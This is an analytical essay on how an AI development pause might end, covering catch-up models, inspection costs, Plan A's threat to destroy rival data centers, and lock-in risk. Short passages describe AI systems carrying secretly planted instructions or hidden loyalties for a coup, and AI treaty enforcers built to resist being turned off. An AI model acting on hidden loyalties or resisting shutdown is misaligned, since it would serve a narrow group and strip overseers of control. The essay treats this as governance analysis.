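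Governments can plan the end of a pause and lift the limits gradually, or a legislature or court can remove them suddenly. An international treaty can collapse, leading each country to resume AI development out of fear of the others. One party can also resume in secret while the rest still comply.

Gan's catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of the time each ending leaves. Suppose the pause begins at the Automated Coder and lasts two years, compute doubles every six months throughout, and takeoff would have lasted 18 months without a pause.

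| How the pause ends | What developers do | Crossing time | Crossing time left once others know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned, in steps | Start with their old amount of research compute, which regulators let them double every three months | 14.5 months | 14.5 months |
| Sudden repeal | Put half of all their compute into capability research, as before | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Collapse of a treaty | Race with all their compute | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
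| Secret violation, discovered after three months | One developer puts half of its compute into capability research | 6.5 months | 3.5 months |

If a planned ending lifts all the limits on one day, the crossing takes 6.5 months, the same as after a sudden repeal, even though everybody knows the date in advance. Companies may also have timed their chip orders for that day. The last row assumes that a cheater can secretly use as much compute as it could openly. With only a sixteenth of that compute, all of it used for capability research, the cheater would need 14.4 months.

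Astral Codex Ten considers the treaty's collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly under Plan A. It points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last of them broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Losing an AI treaty could be more dangerous than losing either of these, because missiles take years to build, whereas the chips would already be running in data centers.

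### Less time to respond each month

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause for 36 months at the start of takeoff, when one is six months ahead of the other. Both continue their safety research and keep adding chips. The paper examines how long the leader has before the follower catches up if the follower secretly resumes.

At first it has 12 months, twice the original lead. The follower gets most of its progress by copying the leader, and a leader that has stopped leaves less and less to copy. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is

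lead × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

where *u* is how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, relative to its own research, when the leader stops. At *u* = 3.9, the catch-up time is double the lead. Gan chose the inputs to match the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year, so the 12 months are an assumption of the model and not a finding.

The time to respond then shrinks, although neither country's AI improves. A secret program that begins in month 24 starts from the same capability as one that begins on the first day but has sixteen times the compute, so it reaches the leader's frozen level in 5.7 months.

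A fixed standard for inspections therefore stops working as the pause goes on. Inspectors who need ten months to find a violation are fast enough at the beginning, but too slow for a violation that begins a year in, because the follower then catches up in 8.6 months.

### What each government would pay for inspections

Gan also asks whether two self-interested governments would keep such an agreement. Each government's payoff, before inspection costs, depends on what both governments do.

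| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In this example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half the control, worth 2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races, and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

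Without inspections, each government does better by advancing whether or not its rival pauses, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. With inspections, a government that discovers a violation in time can restart its own program, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. Since each government gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, cheating stops being attractive once the chance of a timely discovery reaches about 32 percent, or (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0).

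As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32 percent. If the leader has *w* months, inspections need to find violations at an average rate of 0.383/*w* a month. Gan assumes that inspections reduce each government's payoff by 27 times this rate. Neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the amount it gains when both countries pause instead of racing.

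| Month of the pause | Time to respond | Cost of inspections to each country | Gain left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the leader has 6.9 months to respond. After that, both governments would rather race than pay for enough inspections.

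Halving the cost of inspections makes cooperation last much longer, until month 31.8. By then, too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from ever beginning. Cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a violation or compute doubles every three months instead of six.

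The agreement also lasts longer if it requires both countries to do the same safety research. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk under a 36-month joint pause by about a third, which would lower the assumed 10 percent to 6.8 percent. Pausing together is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so each government is less tempted to cheat and values inspections more. Cooperation lasts until month 25.5, although the follower could catch up just as fast as before.

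The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. A 32 percent chance of discovery may be enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To hold that government's chance of success to 10 percent, each country would have to give up 5.2 at the start, more than three times what cooperation is worth.

The dates also change if the governments assume the much higher risks in Gan's own takeoff scenario, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At first the leader would rather let the follower win than join such a race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

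A further assumption is that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI first, in month 39.6. The shrinking time to respond is a serious problem only if a country could do lasting damage with a temporary lead.

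### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Plan A would pause AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the 18.9 months that cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. But compute would grow more slowly, by a factor of about 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 according to the AI Futures Project's supplement (quoted by Forethought), compared with 4 in Gan's model. At a middle rate of 1.6, research capacity would take about 57 months to grow as much as it does in 18.9 months in Gan's example. If nothing else were different, the agreement might last for nearly the whole pause.

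Other differences make Plan A's pause harder to sustain. American and Chinese developers would have similar amounts of compute and know the same methods. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute catches up in 4.4 months, even at the start of the pause. The two countries would never agree to pause at the assumed cost of inspections, but they could begin a pause at half that cost.

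If the rivals are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. An agreement can then work only if the cheater needs a large lead to do anything decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if the required lead equals the progress a developer makes at full speed in the first 12 months of takeoff, but it never starts if the first six months' progress is enough.

Plan A's pause would also begin with AIs that are much better at research than those at the start of Gan's pause, so a violator could move far faster. Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion might take days or weeks. A rival would have little hope of restarting in time, and Plan A relies on a different threat.

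### Mutually assured compute destruction

The threat is that each side could destroy the other's new data centers. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he wants a failed deal to return the world roughly to where it was before the deal. Destroying the data centers built since then would remove most of the overhang.

Under the plan, the United States and China could each cut off the other's AI computing in two ways. New American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, where China could seize them, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, where the United States could seize them. Kokotajlo hopes seizing them would be less likely to start a world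 war than missile strikes on data centers near Washington. He recommends using both methods because people may distrust either one alone.

Davidson's first doubt is that detecting a violation could take several days, by which time the intelligence explosion may be over or well under way. Plan A would address this by publishing the activity of research data centers as it happens, so that rival companies, foreign governments and academics can all look for violations. Kokotajlo thinks this would work much faster than monthly audits. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. By the project's own assessment, important work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

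Destroying the cheater's data centers could also be slow, especially if its troops were ready to defend them. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own sites. This gets harder when more than two countries have advanced AI. If Europe caught up, for example, the United States might have to trust China to destroy some of Europe's data centers.

He worries most that the side that was cheated would choose not to destroy anything. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace between nuclear powers, but under Plan A it would let the cheater continue. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centers, China would expect to lose its own in return. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. By then these might make up most of the economy.

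Destroying chips wouldn't help China win the race either. Each country would keep some older chips in storage, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. Davidson calculates that China's compute would fall from half that of the United States to a tenth. China would have good reason to race instead, unless its leaders were convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would probably end in an AI takeover. Presidents also change, and even a few days of deliberation might be too long.

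Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be enormous and thinks they should be, because otherwise governments might threaten each other's data centers over a tariff. He imagines a new American president who lets companies go ahead because safety research has made real progress. Other governments are uneasy, but not frightened enough to wreck their economies over it. He calls this "a massive improvement over the default status quo", because people would have had several slower years to study the risks, and governments would have judged the remaining danger fairly low.

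This is a reasonable defense of Plan A compared with an unrestrained race, but it doesn't show that the threat would prevent a very fast crossing. Governments may underestimate the danger, and Kokotajlo himself says his greatest worry is regulators approving something unsafe. If regulators make that mistake, the extra chips leave much less time to notice it.

Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically, without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. False alarms seem more likely than with nuclear weapons, because radar can detect a missile launch, while experts may disagree about whether a training run is dangerous. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan makes this point and adds that a country less dependent on AI might trigger the destruction deliberately to weaken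 a more dependent rival.

### Who decides when to resume?

The same critic complains that Plan A explains in detail how governments could monitor and destroy each other's chips, but not how they would settle a disagreement without destroying them. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree to a ban, and the critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

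Treaties usually try to narrow such disputes. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling complaints so that the stronger country doesn't automatically win. Under Plan A, China would probably reject any body in which America's allies could outvote it, and the United States would likewise object to one that favored China.

Kokotajlo replied that the project had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He still thinks that open research and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to handle each case as it came. The critic answered that leaders wouldn't sign without clearer rules, because signing would put their economies at a rival's mercy.

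The missing procedure matters most when the pause is supposed to end. Plan A doesn't oblige anyone to resume in 2040, and the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment. Somebody would have to decide whether it had been solved. If American regulators decided it had and Chinese regulators decided it hadn't, the United States could wait without a deadline or resume and risk losing its data centers. The pause could then collapse instead of ending as planned. To prevent this, the countries could agree before the pause on what evidence would be enough, who would judge it, and what each side could do if the judges disagreed.

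### Leaving less to release

Governments can also reduce the overhang itself, most surely by limiting chip production, as Davidson prefers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this would leave more time after a breakdown because countries could start building data centers again, but building them takes a long time. He said he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that did this. The project's *Additional research for Plan A* also accepts that limiting compute could address Davidson's worry and would be easier to enforce than the published plan.

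A complete freeze on compute would leave the crossing time unchanged, and a looser limit would still help. If compute doubled over the two years instead of growing sixteenfold, the crossing would take 14.4 months. In Gan's agreement model, a complete freeze would also keep the time to respond from shrinking.

The drawback, as Davidson accepts, is that AI may be harder to make safe. Kokotajlo gives the example of a safe design that needs ten times as much compute as an unsafe one. A growing supply of chips could make up the difference in a year or two, but without more chips the safe design might slow everything down tenfold.

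If the chips already exist, regulators can release them in steps. One way is Plan A's capability ceiling, which both countries would raise together. Each level needs a waiting period, because developers with plenty of chips would otherwise reach every new ceiling almost immediately. With ten equal steps and two months of waiting between them, takeoff after the two-year pause would last about 23 months. Developers would spend 18 of those months waiting and only about 5 advancing. Advancing would take less time than the 6.5 months after a sudden repeal because compute would keep growing during the waits. A limit on research compute would slow the advance itself, but regulators might find it harder to tell when a system had become dangerous. Using the ceiling and the compute limit together would give inspectors time to study each level and more warning of the next.

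After a two-year pause, a company would need only a thirty-second of its compute to progress at the pace it would have kept without the pause, so governments could also require it to use the rest for customers or safety research. The rule would have to start on the day the pause ended. If legislators waited to see whether companies raced, much of the decisive period might be over before they passed the rule.

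The choice of rule matters even more when a rival country isn't slowing down. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If the leading country limits its capability research to 5 percent of compute and puts 25 percent into safety, the chance falls to 41 percent. A monthly limit on risk instead raises the chance to 97 percent, and a rule that only older models may do research raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which gives the rival time to catch up and adds a second dangerous project. All these figures assume the danger ends when the first country finishes. If both have to finish, the chance is 86 percent even when the leader keeps to the 5 and 25 percent shares.

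Rules about how companies use their chips also depend on enforcement. They can slow a planned restart, and they can survive the repeal of a pause if they are in a separate law. They would do little after a treaty collapsed, because a government that wanted to race could move chips from serving customers to research within days. A limit on chip production would still delay such a government, because it would have to build the factories first.

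## Whether a faster passage makes lock-in more likely

A shorter takeoff period doesn't necessarily make lock-in more likely, though people on both sides of the overhang debate usually assume it does, and the assumption is plausible. If the period lasts three months instead of a year, courts, voters and rivals have less time to resist someone who is seizing power, but that person also has less time to seize it.

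### How AI could make an arrangement permanent

In their 2022 report *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values almost indefinitely. A constitution's wording lasts for centuries, but the judges who interpret it die, and their successors read it differently. A digital mind can be copied exactly and stored in many places, so no single disaster would destroy it. An institution could consult the original mind on new questions and replace any AI whose values had drifted with a fresh copy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

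*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a regime might take power and keep it. Whoever controls an automated army can use it for a coup, and control could pass to an insider who had secretly planted instructions in its AI systems, or to a foreign government that hacked them. A company with the best AI might build an army from scratch. To stay in power, a ruler could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep restoring the whole AI workforce from it. Lock-in can also happen without a tyrant. Two governments could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them, and the treaty might continue even if both came to regret it.

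People disagree about how long any of this would last. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest points in the blog's own argument that this could be the most important century in history, and calls the blog's treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". But even a regime that lasted only a few centuries would be a disaster for everyone who lived under it.

None of these methods depends on how quickly AI developed. A ruler with a loyal automated army could be just as hard to remove after a ten-year takeoff as after a ten-week one. Speed matters only if it affects who gains such power and whether anyone can stop them.

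### A small lead

One common argument is that fast progress turns a small lead into a decisive one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple example in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²). If one country is a single unit of time ahead of another on this path, its economy is larger by a factor of

e^((*t* + 1)² − *t*²) = e^(2*t* + 1)

The ratio is about 20 at *t* = 1 and about 150 at *t* = 2, although the lead in time hasn't changed. With steady exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant.

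A faster AI takeoff can leave a rival less far along when the leader finishes. A rival six months behind would be well into an 18-month takeoff by then, but only starting a six-month one.

But a pause can shorten the lead as well as the passage. Suppose the leader reaches the Automated Coder, a rival is six months behind, and both stop for a year while their compute grows at the rate Gan assumes. Without the pause, they would finish takeoff in months 18 and 24. With the pause, applying Gan's catch-up formula to each separately gives months 23.2 and 27.9. The lead shrinks from 6 months to 4.6, but the rival's capability when the leader finishes is the same as it would have been without the pause.

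So a pause doesn't necessarily make the leader more dominant if everybody obeys it. It does if the leader's stock of chips grows faster than the rival's, or if one of them cheats. The calculation also leaves out copying, which could help the rival catch up.

### Fewer people decide, and mistakes last

A better argument is that human decisions don't speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. In their version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

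A legislature has no time to debate a decision that must be made in 20 minutes, so whoever is in the room makes it. If the passage is short, a president or the head of an AI company might have to decide within days who may use a new system and for what. They might act in good faith and still end up with powers that nobody had agreed to give them. AI advisers could help, but somebody still has to read their advice and decide whether to trust it.

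Fast crossings also leave less time to correct mistakes. Many institutions have minimum delays that don't depend on how urgent the problem is. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the law required them to announce it 15 days ahead. A one-month delay is tolerable in an 18-month crossing but takes up a third of a three-month one. Replacing an official or a chief executive can take much longer. And if the mistake was to give someone too much power, that person will try to prevent the correction.

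Both problems depend on calendar time, so they get worse after a pause with an overhang even if the leader is no further ahead.

### What a would-be ruler needs time for

Some ways of seizing power are slow because they require new factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a new power plant or high-tech factory takes about one to three years to build. Tesla's factory in Shanghai, one of the fastest, took ten months. Unless AI makes construction much faster, a three-month crossing would be over before the leader had opened a new robot factory. A rival who arrived 4.6 months later might still be in time to stop the leader from building an army.

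A short takeoff period is somewhat less dangerous than it looks, because the lock-in window may stay open well after it ends. But the extra time only helps against people who need to build something before they can seize power. A president who already commands an automated army, or a company that can hack one, might need only a few days.

A slow passage also has dangers. If a government adds a little more AI surveillance every year, there may never be a moment when enough people object. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a similar "boiling the frog" problem in AI progress, because people may never agree that something serious is happening if each advance is modest. They suggest choosing in advance a trigger that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. They also discuss a gradual path in which people hand over one task after another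 to more competent AI systems until they no longer have much control. More time would help on that path only if people used it to reconsider.

### More capable projects when the restraint ends

A long pause could also increase the number of competitors. Under Plan A, many more companies and countries would have the chips and methods for an intelligence explosion by the late 2030s than in 2030. This might prevent lock-in, because it would be harder for a single project to overpower nine equally capable rivals than one weaker rival.

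Davidson is much less optimistic about having more projects. In Forethought's article on Plan A, he counts it as a second kind of dry tinder, alongside the possible speed of an explosion, because each additional project might break the deal. If every project has an independent 5 percent chance of secretly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with two projects and 40 percent with ten. Ten projects would then carry a lower risk of a single winner than two only if a cheater were less than about a quarter as likely to win. Even then, having ten could increase the risk of losing control to AI, because racing developers take less care.

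Projects can also cooperate. Davidson warns that if Europe caught up and placed some of its data centers where only China could destroy them, Europe and China could start an intelligence explosion together, and the United States couldn't stop it.

Davidson fears that China would win a race after a failed deal, even if the two countries destroyed each other's data centers. China would have much less compute, but it would still know the best methods and probably the best chip designs, and he thinks its industrial strength could make it dominant. He considers a single global dictator the worst possible outcome for the concentration of power, so he would like a version of the plan that does more to preserve America's present advantage.

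This would lower the chance of a Chinese victory but raise the chance of an American one, which is an improvement if American institutions would restrain the winner. Courts and elections might well do so if they still worked, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's account of coups also applies to democracies, and a company could seize power.

The number of projects that can *train* the most capable AI matters for racing. For resisting a power grab, it may matter more how many people can *use* it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to keep access to the best models, and also want data centers and the chip industry spread across democratic countries. A government could do the first without much of the second. If courts, legislators, journalists and foreign governments all had AI about as good as the president's, they would have a better chance of noticing and opposing a coup, even if only three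 or four closely watched projects trained the models. (They would still depend on those projects not to hide instructions in the models or cut off access.)

### Lock-in caused by the restraint

A pause needs someone to enforce it. Belrose thought that a global authority strong enough to do so could become a permanent tyranny, and Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a strong control apparatus could shift the future in a totalitarian direction. At a DealBook panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most capable models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak described a training ban as "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026).

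Hodak's description seems exaggerated for a short ban. Governments have restricted nuclear material and chemical weapons for decades without turning the world totalitarian, and large data centers are hard to hide. A long ban is different because better methods let fewer chips do the same work. If inspectors begin by watching for clusters of 100,000 chips, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, they would have to look for clusters of about 400 chips after five years and two chips after ten. The real decline might be slower, because a ban would hamper research and some methods work well only at large scale, but the description would still fit the tenth year of a ban much better than the first.

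Bostrom also warns that a pause might exempt national security, which would push AI work from civilian companies to the military. This could be the most direct way for a pause to lead to lock-in. The public and the courts would have only old models, while the people who already controlled the weapons would keep getting better AI and face less competition.

Enforcement could become permanent even if nobody planned it. Governments can send their inspectors home, but if AI systems enforced the treaty, as Davidson has suggested for the destruction of data centers, governments might find it hard to turn them off, especially if they had designed the systems to resist a government that changed its mind. An expiry date would guard against this, but it would bring back the sudden ending that makes an overhang dangerous. Regular votes on whether to continue, with a gradual restart of AI development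 if a vote failed, would probably be better than either permanent enforcement or an expiry date.

The pause could also become permanent. Bostrom imagines governments introducing a brief moratorium and repeatedly extending it, without ever formally deciding to give up superintelligence. KatjaGrace thinks an extremely long halt is unlikely. She compares people who fear one to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if the technology is so valuable, later generations probably won't forget it. She suspects that people who worry about a permanent halt trust the present generation too much and future ones too little, though she admits she may be missing something.

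Future generations may remember the technology and still keep the ban. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force half a century later. But few people stood to gain much from supersonic flight. A government that expected superintelligence to cure most diseases, or to defeat its enemies, would have far stronger reasons to lift a ban. wolajacy would reply that permission isn't enough, because once investors have left, nobody may be able to restart the industry. Losing investors might delay a restart by decades, but it's hard to see why it would prevent one forever.

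Part of the disagreement is about whose interests count. Bostrom's calculations include only people alive today. For most of them, an 80-year halt would be as bad as a permanent one, since they would die before it ended. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations will see an 80-year halt as a long delay that people can still end. On that view, a regime that nobody can ever remove is far worse, and a long halt could be worthwhile if it made such a regime less likely.

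### Five years to prepare, or nine more months in the window

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier as one way to slow it. If developers find better algorithms now, AI will have fewer left to find later, and the most rapid changes will be easier to handle. Like Altman's 2023 argument, this proposal gives up time before takeoff to get more time during it.

In one possible future, people get five years to prepare, but an overhang then shortens the lock-in window to three months. In another, they get no time to prepare and a window of one year. People in the first future have 60 more months before the window and nine fewer inside it. If the value of each month simply added up, a month in the window would have to be worth about 6.7 earlier months for the two futures to be equally good.

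But the months do different work. Suppose someone tries to seize permanent power on the first day of the window. Institutions need *r* months on average to stop the attempt, with the same chance of success every month, and the window lasts *w* months. If preparation prevents a share *s* of such attempts from ever starting, the chance that someone succeeds is

(1 − *s*) × e^(−*w*/*r*)

The table assumes that unprepared institutions need six months on average. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the number.

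| How people use the earlier time | Average time to stop an attempt | Attempts prevented | Chance of lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier time, one-year window | 6 months | 0% | 14% |
| Five years wasted | 6 months | 0% | 61% |
| Would-be rulers use the five years to weaken courts and rivals | 12 months | 0% | 78% |
| Institutions become twice as fast | 3 months | 0% | 37% |
| Institutions become four times as fast | 1.5 months | 0% | 14% |
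| Institutions become six times as fast | 1 month | 0% | 5% |
| Institutions stay slow, but safeguards prevent most attempts | 6 months | 80% | 12% |

If preparation only makes institutions faster, it has to make them four times as fast to compensate for a window a quarter as long, which would be hard for a legislature even with five years' notice. If it only prevents attempts, it has to prevent about 78 percent of them. A mixture is more realistic. Institutions that became twice as fast and also prevented two-thirds of attempts would reduce the chance of lock-in to about 12 percent.

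The result depends heavily on how slow institutions are to begin with. If they need two years on average, the longer window doesn't help them much. Lock-in has a 61 percent chance with a one-year window and an 88 percent chance with three months. To make up the difference, preparation has to prevent only about 31 percent of attempts. If institutions need just two months, a year is nearly always enough, and preparation would have to prevent about 99 percent. So anyone who thinks governments are very slow should usually prefer the five years, provided governments can do something useful with them.

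Some safeguards can only be set up early. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that China and the United States might both agree now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever builds it first. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of enormous wealth to a 20 percent chance of all of it, but once one country has won, it has no reason to agree. Similarly, almost everyone in a democracy can support a law against any small group taking over the government while nobody knows which group might be able to. AI researchers can also refuse to work for a reckless company, but they lose most of that influence once AI does their jobs.

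Other safeguards have to wait until the technology exists. Nobody can check a model for hidden loyalties before it is built, although legislators can decide in advance who may command an automated army. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should leave some problems for later, when AI can do years of today's work very quickly. Rules written five years in advance may also not suit the technology that is eventually built.

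The largest uncertainty is whether people would use the five years well. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that remarkably few important decision-makers recognized the possibility of an intelligence explosion. More have since, largely because AI has advanced quickly, so a pause could make the problem seem less urgent. Five years is also longer than an American presidential term, so a new president could undo the last one's preparations. The safest preparations would be those that are hard to reverse, such as a treaty or a constitutional limit on who controls automated forces. But that also makes them a mild form of lock-in, and a bad rule adopted early could be difficult to remove.
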